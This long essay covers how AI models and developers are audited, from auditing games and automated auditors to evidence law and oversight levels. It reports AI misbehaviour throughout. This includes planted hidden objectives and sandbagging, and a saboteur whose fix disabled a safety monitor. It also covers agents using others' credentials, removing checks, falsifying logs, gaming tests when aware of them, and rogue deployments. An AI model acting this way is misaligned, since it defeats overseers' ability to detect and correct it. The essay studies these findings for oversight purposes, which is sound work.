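To find out whether a detection method works, researchers need a model whose fault they already know, so they train a fault into a model and ask colleagues who don't know what it is to find it. The best-known of these auditing games is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues. Their model's hidden aim was to get high scores from the reward model, a program that scores a model's answers during training. It exploited biases in that program and concealed that it was doing so.

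*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the planted aim. Dillingham and colleagues cite this experiment against relying on black-box access, because the auditors needed the weights and the training data. But the way researchers plant an aim may also make it easier to find. Other researchers rebuilt the model with invented documents, examples of the behaviour, and a further stage that taught it not to confess. Anyone who can search the training data may find such documents, but a developer that created a fault by accident would not have written any.

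Auditors did much worse in a game that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran with Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes the game, in which auditors looked for models that sandbag, meaning that they hide how capable they are. One team prepared five models. Two deliberately did badly on certain tests, and the other three were honest but had harmless oddities meant to confuse the auditors.

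The searchers spent 160 person-hours questioning the models and examining their activations, and classified one of the five correctly. They judged that four models were sandbagging, but only one of those was. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they got two out of five right. Coin tosses would have got 2.5 right on average.

After training on a single correct answer to a test question, every sandbagging model performed at its full ability. Some of the honest models improved too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. An outsider could use this method to learn how dangerous a model is, which is often the more urgent question, but not whether it had been deceiving its testers. Taylor and colleagues warn that the method might work less well on models that sandbag for reasons of their own.

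Anthropic had a better result in January 2026. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two that had no such training. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations. Sam Bowman, who does this job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to judge the models and got all five right. In one conversation, a saboteur was asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, and its repair made the monitor detect nothing.

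The saboteurs had no training in evading an audit, which probably explains much of the difference from AISI's game. They also misbehaved mostly on Anthropic's internal work. Bowman found some sabotage in ordinary coding tasks as well, but an outsider with no examples of the internal work would have had fewer tasks in which to find it.

### Automated auditors

Human auditors are scarce, and they can't repeat a test once they know which behaviour was planted in the model. Researchers have therefore started using AI agents as auditors. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that one of its agents had found seven of ten planted behaviours.

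Sheshadri and colleagues made the test harder with AuditBench, a set of 56 models. They took 14 behaviours, including constant flattery and a hidden preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained each one into four models in different ways. They also trained all the models not to confess. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each investigation with ten guesses at the behaviour, and succeeded if any was right.

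The agent succeeded in 35.5% of investigations when it could only chat with the model under test. Its best tool, which used a second model to write many varied texts for the tested model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. On the models that were hardest to audit, the average across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than about two percentage points. Every model had a planted behaviour, so these figures don't measure how often the agent would wrongly report one in a model without any.

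Tools that examined the models' internal activity did worse than the best tools that used only the models' output. This seems to contradict Casper and colleagues, but the agent often misread or ignored useful evidence, and a more capable agent might do better with the same data. The agent also had no access to training data, unlike the successful teams in Marks's experiment.

Deeper access did help with a later tool. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained a small add-on to a model's weights that makes the model describe what it has learned to do. With this tool, the AuditBench agent succeeded 59% of the time, against 53% for the next best method they tested. The lead may be smaller, because AuditBench's own figure for its best tool is 58.0%. On the rebuilt version of Marks's model, the add-on revealed 16 of 52 trained behaviours, while the model revealed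 two without it. But the add-on never revealed that all the behaviours served the aim of pleasing the reward model, so an outsider would have seen the odd habits but not the aim behind them.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports success on all seven of the AuditBench models it used. The researchers had screened thirteen models and left out six that did not show their planted behaviour clearly enough to pass a check set in advance. Auditors may therefore sometimes miss a behaviour because it is weak.

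*Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that it is unclear whether any of these success rates apply to faults that arise by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that planted faults are easier to find, because training a model on one narrow behaviour leaves a concentrated trace.

Developers have also found faults that nobody planted. OpenAI said in December 2026 that its auditing agents had caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records without telling the user, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). OpenAI gave these agents a great deal of computing power, but a newspaper could run a similar search on a public model at whatever scale it could afford.

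### Why a clean result may mislead

Suppose an audit finds nothing. A post on the blog of Redwood Research argues that this is reassuring only if the audit would reliably have caught a misaligned model. If m is the chance that the model was misaligned before the audit, and r is the share of misaligned models that the audit catches, the chance that it is misaligned after a clean result is

m(1 − r) / (m(1 − r) + 1 − m)

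This assumes that the audit never flags an aligned model. If m is 10% and r is 58%, as with AuditBench's best tool, the chance that a model that passes is misaligned falls to 4.5%. If r is 22%, as on the hardest models, it falls only to 8%. An audit that caught 95% of misaligned models would reduce it to about 0.6%, but nobody knows whether any current method is that good on a real model.

Evaluation awareness could make r lower in real audits than in the auditing games, because a model that behaves well only in tests would pass, as Volkswagen's cars did. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to sort 746 transcripts into 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Given a random transcript of each kind, the models rated the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among each American company's models, the newest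 scored highest. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level within months.

Testers can reduce the problem by making tests more realistic. In the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), four models from Anthropic and OpenAI did little better than chance at telling the institute's coding tests from its staff's real use of a coding agent. The institute could compare its tests with its own real use, but a court's expert or a reporter would usually have to guess what normal work inside a developer looks like. Realistic tests also go out of date quickly, since OpenAI has found that a setting that convinced one generation of models can look artificial to the next.

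A model that can recognise a test when asked doesn't always think about it while working. Testers often look for written remarks such as "this may be a test" in the chain of thought. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the rate of these remarks rose from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They treat such figures as a lower bound, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, concludes that safety claims based on tests can mislead unless they state which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

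Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they think they are being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews several experiments in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models misbehaved, and another in which the effect on answers was small at most. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a forum post, describes a task that tempted models to cheat. Fable 5.2, a new Anthropic model, cheated 34% of the time, but only 7% when a line in the instructions said that the task was part of a benchmark. The same line barely affected its predecessor, which cheated 57% of the time without it and 53% with it. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

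Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. Two OpenAI researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, compared how often six models obeyed warnings in a safety test and in similar real coding work. All six obeyed less often in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. According to Infobae, the researchers explain that the models wrote that they were being tested in 57% to 84% of the test runs, but often guessed the test's purpose wrongly. They succeeded 61% of the time when they realised it was about obeying warnings, but only 23% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they took the warning for a trick. The tests matched real work only approximately, but a reporter who published such a result without checking real use could accuse a developer unfairly.

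A model that harms real people because it mistakes them for a simulation is dangerous, though developers may argue that it misbehaved only because it thought nothing was real. UK AISI (2026) faced this question after Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task during one of the institute's own tests in July. The institute recommends that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, because some models also mention simulations in real use.

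### Reasoning that is harder to read

METR relied on chains of thought to judge what OpenAI's agents knew during the attack on Hugging Face. Later investigators may learn less this way. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to write anything incriminating. The company's fuller report on the model calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

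Most of OpenAI's evidence comes from tests in which it pushed Astra to evade its monitors. Astra could hide its underperformance and sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. OpenAI found no sign that the model was passing hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, and it considers Astra better aligned overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. That is encouraging, but a monitor that relies partly on a model's reasoning will also raise fewer flags if the model writes less of it down. OpenAI concluded that auditors need methods that go beyond reading the chain of thought.

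Some experts worry more about future models than about Astra, which uses a design called a looped transformer (Fortune, 2026). Several researchers feared that other companies would copy the design and extend it until people could not follow a model's reasoning at all. Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable.

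If a model's reasoning were not readable, outsiders would have to infer its motives from what it did. They could probably still prove that an agent had broken into a server, but would find it harder to tell whether the break-in was deliberate or a mistake. Apart from the weights, the most useful remaining evidence would be a large record of the model's behaviour in real use, which outsiders rarely have.

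### Whether disclosure still helps

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that demands for transparency wrongly assume people will understand what companies disclose about the most capable AI systems. He compares six ways of governing AI. At one end is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its maker keeps the method secret, but any statistician could assess it if the law required its publication. At the other end are frontier models that recognise tests and change their behaviour. Rost thinks an auditor with the weights and training logs of such a model might still be unable to predict its behaviour in real use. He also thinks disclosure fails where a company writes its own rules and judges its own compliance, because no outsider is in a position to use the information.

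AISI's game supports part of this argument. The searchers had the models and permission to retrain them, and still did worse than chance. The introspection add-on also needed the weights, yet it missed the hidden aim. But these results concern what auditors could learn from the models alone. The team that built the sandbagging models knew which ones they were, and the searchers could have identified them within minutes from the team's training files. So when a developer has deliberately given a model a secret loyalty, forcing the developer to disclose its training records could work well even if nobody can interpret the weights.

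Disclosure can also reveal what a model has already done. A model may change its behaviour when it detects an audit, but it can't change the record of its past actions unless it can tamper with the logs, as some of the agents METR studied tried to do. Australia learned about the Medicare break-in from old records that OpenAI searched, and nobody had to explain why the agent did it.

Rost's argument about self-governing companies seems even weaker for courts and legislatures, because a subpoena or discovery order gives the information to someone outside the company. He rated all the cases himself, but he is careful to present the pattern as a hypothesis, and he accepts that the frontier companies may score badly because their commitments are voluntary, regardless of what their models can do. His argument is strongest for a fault that nobody planted and that hasn't yet caused harm. Investigators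 would then have no incriminating memo or incident to look up, and the auditing games give little reason to expect that the weights alone would reveal the fault.

### Whether a court could treat a finding as proof

A US federal judge admits an expert's evidence only if the method behind it is reliable. Judges usually ask whether anyone has tested the method, how often it gives the wrong answer, and whether other specialists have reviewed and accepted it. Auditing methods can meet some of these conditions, since researchers have tested and published them, but Taylor and colleagues say that ten models and one team of searchers are too few to estimate an error rate. AuditBench measures how often its agent finds a planted behaviour, but not how often it would report one in a model that has none.

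Confessions drawn out with special tools would be especially easy to challenge. When Sheshadri and colleagues altered models' internal activity to make them more honest, the models often admitted to faults they didn't have. Shenoy and colleagues found that their add-on made AISI's sandbagging models describe some kind of sandbagging in 33.0% of answers, against 15.8% for similar models that weren't sandbagging. If a judge had thought there was a 10% chance that a model was sandbagging, one such answer should raise it to only about 19%:

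0.1 × 0.330 / (0.1 × 0.330 + 0.9 × 0.158) ≈ 0.19

Civil claims normally have to be more likely true than not, so this would fall well short.

Behaviour that another expert can reproduce would be much stronger evidence. If an auditor claims that a model disables safety monitors, she can give the other side the exact task and let its experts run it many times. They would need the same version of the model, and developers often replace or withdraw versions, so a plaintiff should ask early for an order preserving the weights. The developer could still argue that the test was unrealistic, as Meta did when reporters tested its chatbots. The plaintiff would then need logs showing the same behaviour in real use, or an internal document showing that the developer knew about it.

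Courts sometimes rely on a system they can't inspect. In State v. Loomis, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider risk scores from a program called COMPAS at sentencing, although the program's method was secret and the court could not check it. The court required written warnings about the program's limits and barred judges from letting a score decide the sentence. A judge might similarly admit an AI auditor's report as one piece of evidence among several. But sentencing follows looser rules of evidence than a trial, and a developer that stood to lose billions would contest the auditor's method in detail.

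Even if a finding would not prove a case at trial, it could help outsiders get the records needed to prove it. A plaintiff who has already been harmed could cite it to show that her claim is plausible enough for discovery to begin. A committee chair could send a subpoena without meeting any standard of proof.

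## What AI tools add to an investigation, and what they cannot add

Investigators can also use AI to search the records that people and models leave behind, as reporters already do. Eight of the 2026 Pulitzer Prize winners and finalists disclosed using AI, mainly to search large sets of documents faster, according to The Decoder's *This year's Pulitzer Prizes saw a record number of winners disclose AI*. AP, one of the winners, used a language model to search tens of thousands of leaked documents about Chinese surveillance technology.

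The Pulitzer Prize citation also mentions "secret new uses by the U.S. Border Patrol". AP had reported in November 2025 that the agency was tracking millions of American drivers and using an algorithm to pick out suspicious journeys. So journalists with AI tools have already helped to expose covert state surveillance. But the project took three years and numerous interviews (Peltz, 2026), and it depended on someone leaking the files that the model searched.

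### Making a record from outside

AI can help outsiders make their own record when a system misbehaves in public, though it can't recover a log that a company has deleted. When xAI's chatbot Grok was filling the social network X with sexualised fake pictures, New York Times journalists collected 525,000 images. They ran one program to detect women and another to detect sexual content, and concluded that at least 41% of the posts probably contained sexualised images of women. At five seconds per image, a person would have needed about 730 hours. The figures come from the newspaper's own entry for a journalism award, the Online News Association's *The New York Times's A.I. Toolkit for Investigative Journalism*, which doesn't give the programs' error rates.

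Users can also hand over their own conversations. For another story, a man gave the Times more than 3,000 pages of chats in which ChatGPT had encouraged his delusions. Reporters used AI to map the themes, then gave other chatbots the same scenarios and found that they flattered the user in similar ways. This reporting didn't require a leak from OpenAI but, like the tests of Meta's chatbots, it doesn't show what the company's managers knew.

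### Getting hold of the rest

AI helps outsiders least with obtaining records, because the holder decides what to release. In 2025, for example, Congress ordered the US Justice Department to publish its files on Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender who died in jail in 2019. Officials had suggested months earlier that they had already reviewed everything. In December the department announced that prosecutors and the FBI had "uncovered over a million more documents" that might be related, as Fortune (2025) reported. Outsiders could not have used AI to search these documents while they were still in government offices.

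A House committee published 33,295 pages of Epstein files that September, and a Reddit user soon used AI to build a searchable database of them. The database made the files much easier to use, but they were still partial and redacted, according to 404 Media's *Data Hoarder Uses AI to Create Searchable Database of Epstein Files*.

Courts can also have trouble getting full disclosure from AI developers. In a copyright case in California, Meta listed only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period among the material it had used to train its AI. In September 2026 the judge told Meta's lawyer that this "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. The plaintiffs didn't need AI to notice this gap, but a tool that compared a developer's disclosures with what its model can recite might find less obvious ones, so lawyers would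 know what to demand next. The judge would still have to order the company to produce the material.

### Reading 20 million conversations

AI helps most with recognising what a record shows. Suppose a plaintiff's lawyers want to search a sample of 20 million chatbot conversations, the number OpenAI had to hand over in New York. If each conversation is 1,500 tokens long (a token averages about three quarters of an English word), the sample contains 30 billion tokens. If a model costs $2 per million tokens, it could read the whole sample for about $60,000. A person who spent two minutes on each conversation would need about 667,000 hours, or more than 300 years of full-time work.

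If 20 of the conversations matter, and the model flags all of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, the lawyers get about 20,000 false alarms. Checking them at two minutes each takes another 667 hours, about four months for one person. Only about one flag in a thousand is real, and a reviewer who has dismissed 900 in a row may well dismiss a real one.

The flagged conversations contain about 30 million tokens, so a second, more careful pass would cost $600 even with a model ten times as expensive. If that pass wrongly kept one false alarm in ten, 2,000 would remain, which would take 67 hours to check. This assumes that the second model doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes, as a copy of the same model probably would.

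Finding out what the model missed is much harder. The lawyers could read 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged conversations in 33 hours. If they found nothing, they could be 95% confident that the model had missed no more than about 0.3% of the 20 million conversations in the sample. That is 60,000 conversations, far more than the 20 they are looking for. A better check is to plant 100 invented conversations of the kind they want and count how many the model flags, though real ones may look different.

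Some of the evidence may not be in the sample at all. If the sample is a random share s of all the logs, and an incident is spread over k conversations, the chance that the sample contains at least one of them is

1 − (1 − s)^k

| Share of all logs in the sample | Incident in 1 conversation | In 100 conversations | In 1,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 39% | 99% |
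| 3% | 3% | 95% | over 99.9% |

The New York sample was 0.5% of OpenAI's stored logs by one account and at most 0.1% by the judges' figures. An incident spread over 100 conversations would have had a 39% chance of appearing in the sample by the first account, and at most about 10% by the second. The lawyers would need more logs to raise those chances, since a better model would not change them.

Investigators may need the developer's consent or a judge's order to use the tool. A protective order can bar lawyers from sending conversations to an outside AI company, and a developer may refuse to install the tool on its own machines, as the newspapers say OpenAI did with some of their software.

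### Clues nobody thought to look for

To help reporters search the Epstein files, The New York Times built an AI agent that answered questions about roughly 3 million pages within minutes and linked to the documents. The Root's *What NYT Journalists Are Finding in The Epstein Files* reports that two weeks after the main release, about 24 of the paper's journalists had reviewed only about 3% of the material. At that rate, reviewing all of it would take about 15 months. Most of the pages the agent could search had therefore not been read by anyone at the paper.

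Kirsten Danis, a senior investigations editor at the Times, told the Reuters Institute that "the real challenge is finding the unknowns". Her team began with about 30 names and a list of questions drawn from years of earlier reporting. One of the biggest stories came from a BBC listener who searched for initials, shortened names and places, and found an email that appeared to show the former Prince Andrew sharing confidential documents with Epstein. Police arrested Andrew later that month on suspicion of misconduct in public office.

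An AI agent could try thousands of guesses like hers overnight, and if it searches by meaning, it doesn't need the exact words. That is a real advance on the keyword search OpenAI wanted to run on its own logs. But the listener also had to realise that the email mattered, which meant knowing who the man was and what a trade envoy may not share. In an AI developer's files, the equivalent clue might be a test somebody quietly dropped from a checklist. A reporter who didn't know the test was standard would miss the clue, and so would an agent that had only the files she gave it.

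### From a lead to proof

AI tools invent things, and courts have seen many examples. In May 2025, music publishers suing Anthropic noticed that a statement by one of the company's data scientists cited an article that didn't seem to exist. The article was real, but Claude had given the wrong title and authors when a lawyer used it to format the reference. The judge struck out the paragraph that cited it. That October, two federal judges told Senator Chuck Grassley that their staff had used AI to help draft rulings that the judges later withdrew because of serious errors.

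A misread email is harder to catch than an invented citation, because the email exists and someone has to check what it means. George Zornick of the Guardian told the Reuters Institute that AI could overstate somebody's connection to Epstein, which might lead to a libel claim. The Times therefore treats AI output as a lead, and journalists check each quotation and finding against the original document.

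The same habit solves most of the legal problem. If an AI tool finds a message in which a manager at the fictional developer Larkfield promises to look into the break-in after the launch, the lawyer can submit the message as evidence without mentioning the tool. Federal rules also allow summaries of records too bulky to examine in court, as long as the other side can check the summaries against the originals. An AI-written chronology might qualify if a person has verified it.

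The difficult cases are those where the AI's own judgement is the evidence, such as a claim that 2% of a chatbot's conversations with teenagers were sexual, or that none of a million emails raised a safety concern. No single document can confirm such a claim. An expert witness who relies on AI for this kind of conclusion must pass the usual reliability test for experts under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. It is unclear whether the rule applies when the witness merely typed in the question and printed the answer.

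A committee of judges and lawyers has been trying to close that gap since 2023. In May 2025 it voted 8–1 to publish a proposed Rule 707, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to the law firm Proskauer. The rule would have held machine-generated conclusions to the same standard as an expert's. Mondaq reports that more than 70 written comments followed, and many people complained that the term "machine-generated" was too broad.

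In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) rewrote the proposal but didn't send it forward. Under the new draft, anyone offering AI output as evidence would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system had reliably produced it. A judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests, only in exceptional circumstances. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the result unless an expert shows from validation studies that the system is rarely wrong. In the draft notes, the committee also tells judges to ask what records the system keeps, whether anyone can reproduce its output, and whether the other side can access it.

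An outside investigator could answer most of these questions by using an open model, saving every prompt, and publishing the results of a test with planted examples. A commercial model that its developer might withdraw before trial would be a worse choice.

The rule may never be adopted. Experts who met the committee in October 2026 struggled to distinguish AI output from ordinary software output, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials that autumn as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had already put any version of the rule more than three years away. Until then, each judge will apply the existing rules, and an investigator can't be sure in advance what a court will accept.

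AI also makes genuine evidence easier to deny. Larkfield could claim that the engineer had faked her screenshots with AI, and such claims are becoming more plausible. In a survey of 931 federal judges, though, only 15 reported having dealt with the issue. The committee is holding a draft rule for this in reserve, too. A party claiming that an item is fake would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to believe it. Only then would the other side have to prove that the item was more likely than not authentic. The draft would help whistleblowers, because a company couldn't force them to defend every screenshot just by suggesting it might be fake.

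### Inspectors that read everything

The optimists want to apply this reading power to the whole government. *Rapid fire governance*, an essay that offers its ideas for debate, makes the boldest proposal. Congress would have AI as strong as the president's and as much computing power. Automated inspectors would have "unfettered access" to every instruction the executive branch's AI agents receive, everything they produce and every chain of thought. If the inspectors found illegal conduct, Congress could quickly stop paying for the computers. Citizens would have their own capable open models to check what officials tell them.

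The essay also describes an AI auditor that would watch every stage of a developer's training runs and, if it found nothing wrong, forget what it had seen. No human auditor could promise to forget, and doing so answers one of developers' best objections, that auditors might leak trade secrets. Several independently built AI systems would audit one another, so that one compromised auditor couldn't hide a problem alone.

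Human inspectors can read only a small sample of what an agency does, but AI agents leave logs that other software can easily read. As officials hand more work to AI agents, software could in principle inspect a larger share of the government's work. Rose Hadshar, who studies concentrations of power at the research institute Forethought, favours giving several branches of government the best AI. She told the interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi that if AI helps large numbers of people to coordinate, the majority could become more powerful than it has ever been.

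All of this depends on access, which outsiders usually fail to get. Congress would have to pass a law giving inspectors a right to every log, probably over a president's objections, and in 2026 its committees mostly didn't use the subpoenas they already had. An auditor that deletes what it has examined has another weakness, because nobody could go back and see what it had looked at if a model that passed its audit later turned out to be dangerous. In their draft notes on Rule 707, the judges ask about this kind of deletion.

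### When the other side has AI too

Sceptics answer that the people under scrutiny will have AI as well, and probably better AI. *Extreme power concentration*, a report by the careers group 80,000 Hours, says that people seeking power may deliberately obscure what they are doing. In its fictional scenario set in the 2030s, a company supplies the AI systems that advise a secret government council, and those systems quietly favour the company. The signs are "too subtle for less advanced models to detect", and most people have only less advanced models. The report doesn't treat this outcome as inevitable, since competition between developers could keep strong models available to everyone.

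One old way to hide evidence is to bury it in a mass of paper, as the tobacco companies did, and AI defeats this method more easily than any other. More recently, the Justice Department released the Epstein files out of order, without context, and under names such as "EFTA00008716.pdf". Columbia Journalism Review suggested that confusion may have been the goal.

Withholding records works better, and AI gives companies a stronger reason to do it by making it easier to read them all. A company that expects its opponents to read every page will fight harder against handing over each one, and will write less down. In the invented calculation at the start, a perfect reader doubled the chance of exposure from 4% to 8%. If the company responded by halving the chance that an outsider obtained the record, from 0.2 to 0.1, the chance of exposure would return to 4%.

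AI can also help a company clean up what it releases, as it did with OpenAI's 19 billion redactions. A company could have a model search its archive for embarrassing messages and delete them on a normal schedule, before it had any reason to expect a lawsuit. Staff could have a model check their messages before sending them. If agents do more of the work, fewer people might be around to object to any of this.

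Tools that help people make sense of events can also help those who want to avoid scrutiny. Hadshar's example is software that helps people coordinate, which would also help those planning a coup. Giving everyone better AI may therefore give investigators less of an advantage than optimists hope.

An ordinary public model can understand an email in which a manager decides to keep quiet, even if the company has a stronger model. The gap in capability matters much more when the evidence consists of traces left by an AI system more capable than the one reading them. METR had that problem when it used a public model to read the logs of OpenAI's agents.

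## What permanent oversight of AI developers would need

Past wrongdoing mostly came out after it had done harm, because someone talked or documents got out. Smokers had been dying for decades before Minnesota's lawyers read the tobacco papers, and OpenAI's agents had finished attacking Hugging Face before anyone worked out that they were OpenAI's. Overseers may have to catch a dangerous model earlier, when no employee knows about it, no memo describes it and it hasn't injured anyone who could sue. They could do this only if they already had the necessary records, access and expertise.

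### What has to exist beforehand

The developer would have to record what its models do inside the company and keep the records for longer than the gap between inspections. If an auditor comes once a year and the developer deletes logs after 30 days, the auditor can read the logs of only about 8% of that year's incidents. With quarterly visits the auditor could read about a third, and if the developer kept logs for a year, all of them. The models must also be unable to alter the records, since some of OpenAI's agents falsified theirs. The records need to be complete as well. METR estimated that only about 75% to 94% of the internal traffic from OpenAI's stronger agents was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*.

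An overseer also needs permanent access to internal models, including those the company does not plan to sell. METR's researchers came to OpenAI after the attack, and their terms covered 18 days in June and July. An overseer with permanent access could have asked in May why agents were leaving each other notes.

Overseers must have the expertise to understand what they see and the clearance to see it. A developer can vet its own evaluators, but only the government can clear someone for classified work. Anthropic can't see how the Pentagon uses Claude, so an evaluator inside Anthropic can't either. Congress or an inspector general would need its own cleared experts to find covert state misuse.

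Independence means that an overseer loses neither money nor access by reporting bad news. Arthur Andersen stood to lose money by reporting bad news about Enron, which paid it about as much for consulting as for auditing. Finally, someone must have a duty to report, by a deadline, what the overseer or the developer finds. OpenAI took 30 days to tell Australia about the Medicare break-in, and no one has shown that it broke any law by waiting.

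### Four levels of audit

Brundage and colleagues propose audits at four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much an audit can establish. The cost figures are their own rough estimates.

| Level | Time and access | What it could catch | What it would miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, including its chain of thought, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policy and paperwork | Undisclosed systems and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
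| 2, moderate | Months; samples of logs and training data, decision records, staff interviews, partial access to model internals | Carelessness; broken procedures; cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years; full access to all models and to internal safety messages | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
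| 4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, surprise inspections, tamper-evident logs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

An audit at the lowest level would have done little about the events of 2026, because an auditor who spent three weeks testing one OpenAI model would have had no reason to read the security team's alerts. At the second level she would have read escalation logs and decision records, and might have found the alert of 27 June if it fell within her sample. She could also have checked the claim that OpenAI skipped a safety procedure before GPT-4 reached India, because one of the paper's sample findings is that a company followed its release procedure for a particular model.

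Volkswagen could have passed an audit at the first level by supplying a car that complied with the rules. Brundage and colleagues want auditors at the second level to build a statistical signature of the model they test and compare it with that of the model the company deploys. This would reveal whether the company had swapped models, but not whether the same model behaves differently when it detects a test.

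The paper recommends that every frontier developer meet the first level and that the most advanced soon meet the second. When published in January 2026, it described the third as very difficult and the fourth as infeasible. Its guess was that the third might be ready in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027 if large investments began at once. A certificate would lapse if the company made an important change to the model or its safeguards. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would draw an unfavourable conclusion, much as a judge may when a company intentionally destroys messages.

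The levels mostly measure how far an auditor can trust the company. They help less when the company is honest but its model is misaligned. The auditors in AISI's sandbagging game had access to the models themselves and still misjudged most of them. Even the third level does not rule out unknown weaknesses in the alignment methods the whole industry uses. A higher level probably helps uncover a misaligned system mainly by letting the auditor see what the system has done in real work.

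### Looking for computing that nobody declared

An auditor may also need to know whether she has seen every model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) is about treaties between rival states, but some of its methods would suit an auditor working in one country. She would first check that the company's declared computing was used as the company claims, and then that the company did no undeclared computing.

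Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, which gives it 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. It declares 180 million for training, testing and customers, and the chips were idle for another 20 million. The missing 16 million chip-hours equal about 7,400 chips running for the whole period, enough to need an explanation. A domestic auditor could compare the company's figures with a cloud provider's invoices. The stronger checks that Baker and colleagues describe, such as devices that read the traffic between chips or measure their power use, still need years of engineering or at least extensive testing.

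Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology. An auditor can ask ten engineers the same question separately and compare their answers. Baker and colleagues caution that a whistleblower programme depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are, much as in Grimes's model of leaks, and that interviews depend on whether those people can lie undetected.

This accounting finds large hidden projects, but it would miss the fictional Larkfield agent, which ran its job on a customer's servers and so never appeared in Larkfield's totals.

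### METR's assessment of four developers

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the broadest attempt so far to examine several developers' internal models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including unedited chains of thought, and confidential information on how they used and monitored AI. METR examined whether the companies' agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission.

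METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but couldn't have made one that would withstand serious efforts to stop it. It expected them to get much better at this within months. The assessment ended on 16 March, and OpenAI dates the first notes between its agents to the spring, so METR was right to worry but had probably stopped looking by the time the trouble started. It tentatively planned to repeat the assessment in late 2026.

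The companies could not veto the public report, which was an improvement on METR's earlier arrangements. But until a company approved the use of its confidential information, it could have withdrawn without the public knowing. Companies could also redact that information, and METR mentioned redactions only if it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR admits that it dropped some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to the assessment, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. One reader commented that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." METR stands by its conclusions.

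### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their offices, and Dario Amodei said these evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control. Reuters then learned that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, as The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports.

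Ten days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can insist on narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators get less favourable terms. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, still needs approval before it publishes.

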